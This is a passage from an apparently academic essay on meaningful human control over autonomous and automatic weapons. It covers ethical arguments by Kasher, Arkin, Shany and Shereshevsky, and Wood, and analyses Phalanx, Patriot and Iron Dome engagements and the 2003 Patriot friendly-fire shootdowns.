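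Some people doubt that any fixed ranking could work. Brody (2023), in *Jewish Ethics in the Age of Autonomous Warfare*, describes a meeting of Hamas leaders in a three-storey building in Gaza in September 2003. Avi Dichter, head of the Shin Bet security service, thought that a bomb large enough to destroy the building would be proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the chief of staff, urged the prime minister to call off the strike because dozens of civilians might die. The air force fired a smaller missile at the top floor, but the leaders were lower down and escaped. A duty to put Israeli citizens first seems to favour the large bomb unless the attack would be disproportionate, and the two men disagreed about whether it would be.

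Brody finds sound arguments on both sides. He concludes that the relative strength of values such as human dignity and loyalty to one's own nation varies with the situation, so no algorithm can be relied on to find the right answer every time. That is a good reason not to let a machine decide whether to bomb an apartment building, but it doesn't show that every weapon's use involves such decisions. Brody accepts that self-driving cars may be morally appropriate, because drivers hardly deliberate in the last moments before a crash and an algorithm might bring more deliberation to those moments. The same argument could apply to a gun that has three seconds to stop a missile.

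### Kasher and Ronald Arkin compared

Because Arkin relies mainly on the law of war, armies with very different values could use the same governor. Kasher's rules are specific to one state and its army. Berman cites Sharir's criticism that Kasher bases the army's ethics on democracy and leaves out Jewish tradition. Rules made for one army can be stricter than the law, as purity of arms may be, but they can also favour that army's side in ways that other people have no reason to accept.

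Arkin and Kasher agree that a person must answer for what the weapon does. Arkin tries to arrange this beforehand, through software he calls a responsibility advisor. Kasher thinks there is already a responsible person, as with the mine. Brody suggests a convention that the last human decision-maker bears responsibility. This would give a court someone to hold liable, but it would not ensure that the person understood the weapon, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires.

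Neither Arkin nor Kasher requires a human decision for each attack. Arkin lets a commander's order cover every convoy in a zone, although he recommends an override. Kasher asks those who want a human in the loop to prove that it helps. In the same article, Pnina Sharvit-Baruch, a legal scholar, says that autonomous systems can be lawful only with a human in the loop, but Kasher does not set that condition. His argument does not support premise (2), that control requires a human able to intervene in each attack. He judges the human operator only by whether people make fewer mistakes, so he has no answer to someone who thinks the operator would matter even if the machine made no mistakes.

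### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend exactly that view. They grant for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the law of war better than soldiers. Their objection is that such weapons could not decline to use force that the law permits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them.
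2. A soldier can therefore lawfully spare an enemy, out of pity or for no clear reason at all.
3. This freedom is part of human dignity. It lets the soldier remain more than an instrument of war, and it lets the enemy hope that his fate isn't sealed.
4. A weapon that attacks with no human able to intervene removes this freedom, because its program has already fixed the outcome.
5. So something of moral value is lost even if the weapon never breaks the law.

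They illustrate the second step with George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, which Walzer later discussed. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have let him fire, but he didn't, partly because a man in that state no longer looked to him like a "Fascist".

Shany and Shereshevsky add that a weapon without this freedom might always use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target. This is less of a worry with a machine that obeys purity of arms, which forbids unnecessary force even against legitimate targets. Arkin's governor is also more restrained than the law, because it blocks any attack that its orders don't require. But neither machine could spare someone for a reason that nobody had programmed into it.

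The argument is about why control matters, and it relies on a narrow definition of control. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. Premise (2) is true only because of that definition. They also accept a merely formal ability to choose as sufficient. A soldier who always follows a computer's recommendation still has the freedom they care about, because he could refuse. So does Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser, who knows nothing about the target. The freedom to hold fire is therefore different from informed control, and a weapon's users could have either without the other.

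Shany and Shereshevsky think a requirement of human control has a firmer basis in human rights law than in the law of war, which has no clear rule on it. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that weapons lacking human compassion and judgment raise difficult questions about the right to life, but it did not settle them. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer new rules written for these weapons.

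### An interceptor with nobody to spare

The argument loses most of its force when the target is a missile, because a missile has nobody on board to spare and destroying it needn't kill anyone. An operator who declined to fire would be letting his own crew die, which is different from the restraint Orwell showed. A crew wants an anti-missile gun to use force against every legitimate target, even though that policy sounds terrible when the targets are soldiers. The remaining concern is the operator's own freedom, and the captain has exercised that by deciding to switch the gun on.

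This gives a defender of premise (2) an answer to the difficulty posed by ships' guns. He can say that nobody has meaningful control of the gun in its last three seconds, but that this does little harm when no human life is the target. The gun would then be an exception to the demand for control, not an example of control without intervention. Berman makes a similar exception when he objects only to offensive weapons and says that defensive ones seem permissible, and even obligatory, in self-defence.

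However, Berman counts landmines as defensive weapons, and a mine can kill someone whom a soldier would have spared. The argument depends on who may be hit, and calling a weapon defensive doesn't settle that. If a gun will also fire at piloted aircraft or crewed boats, there may be someone to spare, such as a pilot trying to defect. Falling debris can kill people too. In these cases the gun falls outside the exception, even though its crew still uses it only for defence.

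### Has the choice disappeared or moved?

Shany and Shereshevsky point out a weakness in other arguments from dignity that could also undermine their own. If people program and deploy a weapon to make a lawful attack, they write, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier on the battlefield. A commander can also decline to use force that the law permits, by leaving the weapon switched off or programming it to ignore retreating soldiers and lone sentries. On this view, people are still free to hold fire, but they must decide to do so earlier. The same is true of ordinary artillery, since nobody can spare a person once the shell is in the air.

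They could answer that the artillery crew chose a particular target a moment earlier, whereas an autonomous weapon may select a target days after launch. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. It is a serious objection to a drone that spends a week searching for people to attack, but it barely applies to a gun that a captain switches on as missiles approach.

Another problem is explaining what makes the freedom valuable. Shany and Shereshevsky say that even "sheer whim" would leave the enemy some hope. But engineers could program a drone to spare one target in fifty at random. Its targets would then have some hope too, but few people would think this restored their dignity. If the value lies instead in one person recognising another, the argument depends more on compassion than they want it to. It is then open to the reply by Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar they cite, that we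 must also count the times when soldiers show no compassion and deliberately kill civilians.

They concede that an autonomous weapon could still be justified if it greatly reduced harm, and that their case would weaken if machines learned to imitate human restraint. So their argument raises the standard for such weapons but doesn't rule them out. Still, a commander's choices before an attack can't fully replace human restraint during it. She can exempt the kinds of people she thinks of beforehand, but she would probably not have thought to exempt a man holding up his trousers.

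## How automatic defence systems work and where they have failed

Armed forces have used automatic defences for decades and have investigated some of the worst mistakes, so these systems offer the best evidence on whether people can control a weapon that fires too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Even having time to intervene did not give one Patriot missile crew much control. They had about a minute to decide and still killed two allied airmen.

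### One engagement by Phalanx

In Phalanx's manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor at a control panel fires the gun. Suppose instead that the captain has selected automatic mode and a missile comes over the horizon. The engagement then goes through these steps, in the order that the Department of Defense lists them:

1. **Detection.** The gun's own radar searches the air around the ship and picks up the missile.
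2. **Threat test.** The computer compares the object with stored criteria. Navies and manufacturers publish few details, but air defence systems generally rely on an object's speed and course.
3. **Tracking.** The radar follows the missile, and the computer works out where to aim.
4. **Firing.** The gun opens fire once the missile is in range. The radar follows the shells as well as the missile, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst.
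5. **Assessment.** The computer determines whether the burst destroyed the missile. The gun then stops, keeps firing or turns to another target.

| Step | What people set beforehand | What a sailor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the gun is on, and in which mode | Compare the object with other radars and known air traffic |
| Threat test | The criteria for a threat, and any directions in which the gun may not fire | Look at the object through a camera, if the gun has one |
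| Tracking | How the computer ranks several targets | Switch to manual mode |
| Firing | Permission to fire, by selecting automatic mode | Stop the burst, if there is time |
| Assessment | What counts as a destroyed target | Switch the gun off before the next engagement |

The camera belongs to a newer version, Block 1B. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, Block 1B's control stations let operators see and identify a target before the gun engages it. This helps only if the sailor has time to look. People mostly decide what the gun will hit before the missile appears. After that, a sailor can interrupt the process but can't adjust the criteria for that particular object.

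Lord Astor, speaking for the British government, told Parliament in November 2014 that Phalanx was one of a few defensive systems for which a human doesn't acquire the target but must still authorise the release of weapons. In automatic mode, this can be true only if selecting the mode counts as authorising every shot the gun then fires.

### How much time people have

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so it stays below the horizon until it is fairly close. A standard approximation for the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect it is

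d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. With the radar 16 metres above the water and the missile 4 metres above it, d is 4.1 × (4 + 2), or about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 28 seconds.

The crew can't use all of this time, because the gun has to open fire before the missile arrives and the system itself needs time to respond. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, report a response time of around six seconds for several close-in systems similar to Phalanx, including Goalkeeper. Suppose that Phalanx needs six seconds too, and that it must open fire by the time the missile is 2 km away. The time left for a human decision is then (d − 2 km) ÷ speed − 6 seconds:

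| Distance at detection | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 71 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 km | 21 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 5 km | 4 seconds | None |

So speed doesn't always rule out human approval. A trained sailor could approve a shot at one subsonic missile detected at the horizon. With three or four seconds left, approval would be little more than a reflex, and in the last case even the gun would react too late. If four missiles arrive together, the time per missile falls to less than 18 seconds for the slow ones and five for the fast ones. Bode and Watts point out that at machine speed, a formal power to approve can become a brief chance to veto.

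Drones may justify letting a gun fire without an operator's approval because many can arrive at once, not because they are fast. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second needs more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, which gives an operator time to decide whether to fire at it. If 20 drones approached one gun together from that distance, its operator would have about 25 seconds for each. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in a single night, by the Ukrainian air force's count.

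The current version of Phalanx can engage drones and helicopters as well as missiles. This makes control harder, because few harmless things fly at a ship at 900 metres per second, but many light aircraft fly about as slowly as a drone. An automatic gun that attacks slow objects therefore needs either a broader target profile or better sensors. Thales says the infrared camera on its French Crotale system helps operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, whereas radar shows only that something is there. Operators often have time to use such a camera when the target is a slow drone.

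### Patriot, Iron Dome and active protection

Patriot, which can fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two modes. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's suggestion that a human has to act before Patriot attacks is therefore true only of semi-automatic mode. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, which nobody can do with a shell from a ship's gun.

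John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, mostly for the US Army. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the army would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the army first deployed it in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. The army changed this guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for an operator to manage each one.

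An Iron Dome battery has three or four launchers, each with up to 20 interceptors for short-range rockets, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. The battery's computer predicts where each incoming rocket will land, so operators can ignore those heading for empty ground.

Sources disagree about whether Iron Dome needs human approval to fire. The most specific account, Defense Update's trade press article *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, says the computer compares more than 800 possible interceptions for each target, suggests one, and prompts the operator to approve the launch or choose a different plan. Israel Today similarly reports that soldiers decide in a split second whether to fire, and Block, in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, calls Iron Dome "human-in-the-loop" technology. Human Rights Watch was more doubtful in 2012. In a passage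 that Bode and Watts quote, it described human involvement, "when it exists at all", as accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

On balance, the evidence suggests that operators normally approve Iron Dome launches, but it doesn't rule out an automatic mode for heavy attacks. CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards* mentions a barrage of as many as 130 missiles, which would leave little time to consider each one. An operator who approves a launch in a split second because the display has marked a rocket red is in the loop, but may know little more than the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button when a light comes on.

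Active protection systems defend vehicles in much the same way, but with even less time. Trophy, an Israeli system fitted to tanks, detects incoming anti-tank rockets by radar and fires small projectiles to intercept them close to the vehicle. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second, so nobody inside could approve the response or stop it. The crew can decide when to switch the system on, and their commanders can keep friendly infantry out of its way. During an engagement, such a system is more clearly off the loop than Patriot or Iron Dome. Bode and Watts left active protection out of their study to keep it focused, but recommended further research on it.

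### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units defended against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was starting its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably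 have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

A Royal Air Force inquiry found many contributory factors, including these:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world. They were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The investigators thought that the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have.
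- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen did not know about it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic. The investigators called this "autonomous" operation, but they meant that the battery had poor links to headquarters, not that the machine acted by itself.
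- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The ministry's account says the crew launched the missile, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says they acted on the computer's recommendation. People therefore seem to have decided to fire at the Tornado, although they relied on a false label.

After this, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. They put the launchers on standby so that the units could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an attack, but because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon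 as it became ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. The director had given an order that the attack depended on, and he could have stopped the attack afterwards, but he didn't understand what his order would do. He seems either not to have known which mode the units were in or to have forgotten it under pressure. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after its pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him.

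The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units shot down aircraft on only about 0.005% of them. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a tiny false alarm rate can account for a large share of the shots. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt a missile alert, even if they knew that the computer almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile.

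The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which has its own risks. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission for every engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit can get permission, and Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much the rule would have weakened the defence.

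### Automation bias and other mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Tornado shootdown is a clear example. The army had made such a mistake more likely after 1991, when its confidence in the automatic mode led it to reduce the training and experience of Patriot crews. Bode and Watts report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

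Even well-trained people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, though better training would help. One general described the task to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People who watch a system instead of operating it also lose familiarity with it, so they are slower to notice a problem and to take over. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

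One of the best-known shootdowns of an airliner happened partly because the crew trusted the computer too little. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. The captain decided to fire only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told him that it was descending. Part of the confusion arose because Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American jet that was landing on a carrier elsewhere. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and held fire.

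| Shootdown | Deaths | Who or what fired | Main failure of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (Aegis) | 290 | The captain authorised the attack | The crew misread correct data under stress |
| British Tornado, 2003 (Patriot) | 2 | The crew launched the missile | They trusted a false label |
| US Navy F-18, 2003 (Patriot) | 1 | The system, in automatic mode | An officer did not realise that his order would lead to an attack |
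| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 (Buk) | 298 | Unknown | The launcher was apparently operating without its command vehicle and main radar |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 (Tor-M1) | 176 | Unclear, but probably the crew | They took an airliner for a cruise missile and could not reach their commanders |

Misidentification remains a problem with modern equipment. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived.

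### Is the operators' control meaningless?

Bode and Watts, two researchers in international relations, studied such failures to find out what role air defence systems leave to people. They first catalogued 28 systems used by at least 60 states: 11 close-in systems such as Phalanx, 11 longer-range systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and six for ballistic missile defence. They used government fact sheets, manufacturers' brochures, research reports and press coverage to record each system's automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it could track at once. Russia's S-400, for example, reportedly responds in nine to ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts then examined fatal failures of Aegis, Buk, Tor-M1 and Patriot.

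Bode and Watts found that engineers had transferred tasks to machines over a series of upgrades, leaving operators as supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that human control over specific targeting decisions has become "meaningless", because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate properly and because the operators' part in each decision has shrunk over time. They also argue that the use of these systems has created an unspoken norm about how little human involvement is acceptable, while diplomats are still debating the matter. To have meaningful control, they say, an operator must understand the situation and how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and be able to question the system's output. An operator should also be able to abort an attack.

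The shootdowns support a limited version of this claim. They show that a person can sit at the console, have the power to stop an attack, and still contribute almost nothing to the decision. They don't show how often this happens, because Bode and Watts chose cases that had ended in disaster, and nobody has counted how often a supervisor prevented one. Bode and Watts acknowledge that their catalogue mostly describes what the systems can do, not how crews use them. The F-18 is also the only aircraft in the table that a system clearly shot down in automatic mode. More automation might have helped in the case of Iran Air 655, because the computer's altitude data were right. Software that could only abort attacks, like Kasher's proposal for the aircraft in Gaza, might have blocked an attack on a climbing airliner.

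The failures are weaker evidence against control that people exercise before activation than against control during an engagement. Several causes of the Tornado shootdown were bad choices people made in advance. They had set the criteria too broadly, had not loaded the codes, and had planned the aircraft's route home without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Better choices could have saved the Tornado without giving the Patriot crew more time to decide. The Defense Science Board recommended one such measure, safe corridors for returning aircraft.

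The same evidence shows how easily armed forces can neglect this kind of control. The board said that IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned in 1992 about most of what later went wrong. The standby order before the F-18 shootdown was a precaution taken in advance, but it failed because an officer didn't know, or had forgotten, how it interacted with the automatic mode.

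Recent American work on AI in weapons also gives more weight to what people do before a weapon is used. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The group wants the Pentagon to certify systems before it awards contracts, so that reviewers can see where a system is likely to fail. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should judge AI by how much control people keep over the whole process, and no longer by whether a human is in or on the loop.

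The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and the Phalanx ship's gun seem to function "within the bounds of meaningful human control". It gave three reasons: they work within tight limits in fairly controlled environments, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. Bode and Watts think this assessment is too generous. The shootdowns weaken the argument about overrides, since an override is of little use to operators who can't tell when they need it. But they are a poor test of the argument about tight limits, because the Patriot batteries in Iraq were using broad criteria with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

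## The argument that control can be exercised before activation

With better decisions before the war, the Patriot batteries in Iraq could have had narrower criteria and safer surroundings. Wood argues that such decisions can give people meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop once it is running. If he is right, premise (2) is false, because control does not require that a human be able to intervene in each attack.

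Wood doesn't number his steps, but the argument, which he published online in November 2025, comes to this:

- **W1.** A person has meaningful control over a tool if he can make its effects follow from his own decisions, within bounds he can foresee.
- **W2.** He can set those bounds before he releases the tool.
- **W3.** A competent user, who knows what the tool can and can't do, can then foresee its results well enough.
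- **W4.** So an off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful human control.

Wood concludes only that such control is possible, so one good example would establish it. He isn't recommending these weapons. He excludes any that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that the states and commanders who use them are trying in good faith to obey the law.

### The policy loop and the firing loop

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the **policy loop** and the **firing loop**. People are in the policy loop when they define the rules that a weapon will mechanically follow. The firing loop is the execution of those rules when the weapon fires. Officers on a warship work in the policy loop when they decide how fast an object must be approaching to count as a threat, or in which directions the ship's gun may not fire. In automatic mode, the gun runs the firing loop by itself.

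"Off the loop" refers only to the firing loop, so a person who is off that loop can still have been in the policy loop, where the rules are made. Alistair Burt in effect appealed to the policy loop in 2013, when he told Parliament that setting the parameters is the human element. Wood adds two conditions that Burt left out. The parameters have to be narrow, and the person who sets them has to understand the weapon.

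Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives a separate reason for making decisions early. People who program and activate a weapon can reason slowly and consult others, while someone who supervises it in combat has to rely on quick, intuitive judgement. Heller cites a 1993 experiment in which trained officers from a ship's air-defence unit judged the threat posed by incoming aircraft in simulated scenarios. The officers neglected base rates and the reliability of their sources, and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

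Following Mary Cummings, Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers. In practice this is close to what Wood wants, except that Wood calls the result control.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on a supervisor, but it didn't test planners. Slow reasoning also helps only if the planner has the relevant facts, and it may be impossible to know at nine o'clock where a ferry will be at eleven. The people who chose Patriot's criteria had plenty of time and still chose badly.

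### Tanks and bulldozers

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. He notes that two existing weapons, the Brimstone missile and the Brilliant Anti-Tank submunition, use methods of this kind. The imagined weapon reliably tells tanks from cars, but it can't tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can allow for this in several ways:

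- **Hardware.** A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and a weapon that switches itself off after an hour won't attack anything the next day, unless it malfunctions.
- **Place.** The users can keep it away from building sites and farmland.
- **Hour.** They can release it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be in the field.
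- **Target profile.** They can require radar, sound and vibration all to match, add a camera, or load a list of markings that the weapon must not attack. On soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration, they might switch that sensor off, since otherwise the weapon would find nothing.

To illustrate how much these choices can achieve, suppose that the area contains 20 tanks and that the weapon is equally likely to attack any vehicle that fits its profile.

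| Choice | Civilian machines in the area | How many fit the profile | Chance that a given attack hits one |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| By night | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| By night, with an infrared camera that rules out nine in ten civilian machines | 1 | 0.1 on average | 0.5% |

The commander has reduced the risk from one in three to about one in 200 without being able to intervene in any attack. This is some form of control over what the weapon hits.

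The philosopher Susanne Burri relies on the same kind of choice. In *A case for "killer robots"*, Arandjelović quotes her argument that an autonomous weapon doesn't need sophisticated moral judgement if a conscientious officer deploys it only where it can identify permissible targets. Arandjelović agrees that this makes autonomous weapons permissible in some circumstances, but thinks her condition restricts them more than necessary.

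### Extending a person's will or taking it over

Wood calls a machine **will-extending** when a person has decided what to do and uses the machine to do it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and releases a weapon that can do so. Each vehicle it attacks is a target because of the commander's decision. Wood says the weapon remains under meaningful control even if it hits a bulldozer, provided the commander knew this could happen. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there may be civilians inside.

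A **will-offloading** system takes over a decision that a person was supposed to make. Wood's main example is AI decision-support software, which searches large amounts of intelligence data and recommends targets. A human may approve every strike, but the software makes its recommendation first, and this influences what the human thinks afterwards. People who trust the software more than themselves may stop deliberating and become what Wood calls "meat-robots pressing buttons". He therefore thinks decision-support software can create greater moral and legal hazards than an autonomous weapon, even though it can't fire anything.

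One objection to this is that senior officers set the criteria for the software too, so it might seem to extend their will just as the weapon extends the commander's. Wood replies that anyone who deploys an autonomous weapon has to think about the targets, the bystanders and the limits before releasing it, whereas the analyst starts thinking only after the software has made its suggestion.

This reply compares a careful commander with a careless analyst. But a commander can also accept a weapon's default settings without thinking, and an analyst can check a recommendation properly. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep decision-support software from taking over its users' decisions. His distinction is therefore between ways of using machines rather than types of machine. He goes too far when he says that off-the-loop weapons are "inherently subject" to meaningful human control.

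The distinction is still useful. It implies that a captain who studies the sea and airspace before selecting Phalanx's automatic mode may have more control than a sailor who fires in manual mode whenever the computer recommends it.

### Is the demand for control a ban in disguise?

Wood accuses some campaigners, mainly Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, of presenting a ban on autonomous weapons as a condition for using them. Both groups demand human control over "individual attacks". If a human has to be involved in each attack, he argues, no off-the-loop weapon can qualify. The demand would also outlaw anti-missile guns, active protection systems on tanks and defensive cyber software, all of which may have to act before a person can. It might even outlaw a munition that splits into several warheads, since each warhead's strike could count as an individual attack.

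In a 2016 passage that Wood quotes, Human Rights Watch said that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could effectively guarantee meaningful control. Wood acknowledges in a footnote that campaign groups openly call for such a ban. Human Rights Watch can also argue that missile defences are not its target, since Heller lists it among the supporters of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has said that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to be under meaningful human control.

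Article 36 has a stronger answer, because it requires less than Wood suggests. A person can control an attack without taking part while it happens. Article 36 wants a human to initiate each attack, but it lets one attack cover several targets and doesn't expressly require that a human be able to stop it. This would allow the munition with several warheads, and probably a gun that a captain switches on as a salvo approaches. Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing paper with Richard Moyes, has since said that meaningful human control was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons. In a passage that Wood himself cites, she says it is about processes and rules that humans create and govern, which is not far from the policy loop.

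Wood's charge is more convincing against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which requires a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. It also has some force against Article 36. If a tank crew leaves its active protection system on throughout a day's patrol and two rockets arrive six hours apart, nobody gives a new order before the second interception. Article 36 must then either object to this ordinary practice or count the whole patrol as one attack. Counting it as one attack would be awkward for an organisation that doesn't want a weapon to search for targets for days on one order.

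### Does "meaningful" still exclude anything?

According to Wood, a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his weapon, though not over exactly where the bullets land. He is exercising that control negligently and criminally. Wood thinks anyone who denies that the man has control must also say that wind destroys control, because wind also affects where bullets land.

The comparison with wind isn't convincing. A marksman knows roughly how far the wind will move his bullet, and can allow for it or hold fire. The man shooting into the air knows only that his bullets will come down somewhere in the neighbourhood. W1 requires effects within foreseeable bounds. If bounds that wide are enough, a commander who releases a drone over a province, knowing only that it will attack something there, also has meaningful control.

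Wood says that a person who deploys a weapon has meaningful control only if they know it well enough to foresee its results and to narrow them. A conscript who switches on an unfamiliar gun fails this test, as does the Patriot officer who brought the launchers to ready without realising that one would fire.

But on Wood's account, a competent person who could narrow the results and doesn't bother still has control of the weapon, though Wood would say that this person breaks the duty of distinction. This use of "control" is coherent, but it makes the requirement much less valuable, since a commander could satisfy it while committing a war crime. If meaningful human control is control good enough to satisfy law and morality, the man firing into the air doesn't have it.

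A stricter version of W1 would avoid the problem by requiring bounds narrow enough for the user to be justified in attacking whatever is likely to come within them. The anti-tank weapon could meet this standard at night on empty ground, but the drone over the province could not. Wood's conclusion would still follow, but for fewer weapons.

### The thermostat and the tracking condition

Wood also rejects the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. He imagines setting the thermostat in his office to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting there and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. He says the thermostat is still under his control.

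Because an ordinary thermostat may seem too simple to be a fair comparison, Wood imagines one that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. When he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. If he can change the settings only early in the morning and forgets to, Wood argues, he has failed in his obligations to his colleague but has not lost control of the thermostat.

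A defender of tracking can reply that the condition applies to the people and the device together. The thermostat doesn't need to detect the illness if its owner knows about it and can turn up the heating. Even with the restricted settings, the owner and thermostat together can respond to the colleague's needs if the owner thinks of the visit in time. But if the colleague arrives unexpectedly at noon, neither can respond, and it seems reasonable to say that nobody has meaningful control of the temperature that afternoon. The owner might still be to blame for installing such a thermostat.

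This reply also answers Wood's complaint that the law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because weapons don't make decisions. The condition doesn't require the weapon to track reasons by itself. Wood's example shows that a device can be under control without recognising any moral reason, which helps the case for a ship's gun. But it doesn't show that control continues when neither the device nor any person can respond to a new and important reason.

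### Changes after release

According to W2, people can set bounds in advance on where the weapon goes and what it attacks. But they often can't decide what else will enter the area. Suppose that ten families flee through D-14 on tractors an hour after the commander released the anti-tank weapon. The commander's decision was well reasoned, but the information behind it is now out of date, and without the camera, the chance that a given attack hits a civilian machine is back to at least 33%.

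The risk of such a change grows with time. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

1 − e^(−rt).

At one vehicle every ten hours, r is 0.1. The chance is about 0.8% for a weapon that operates for five minutes, 10% for an hour, and 91% for a day.

Wood accepts that users will probably need more extensive precautions as the time and distance between release and impact increase. He denies that either in itself undermines control, and points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. The formula partly supports him, because the risk rises gradually, with no point at which control suddenly disappears. But the difference between a 0.8% risk and a 91% risk is large enough to matter. In war the real risk may be higher still, because an enemy who knows about the weapon can move among civilians.

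So W2 is most plausible for a weapon that operates briefly, or in a place where civilians rarely go or where its users can keep them out.

### Software that its users can't fully predict

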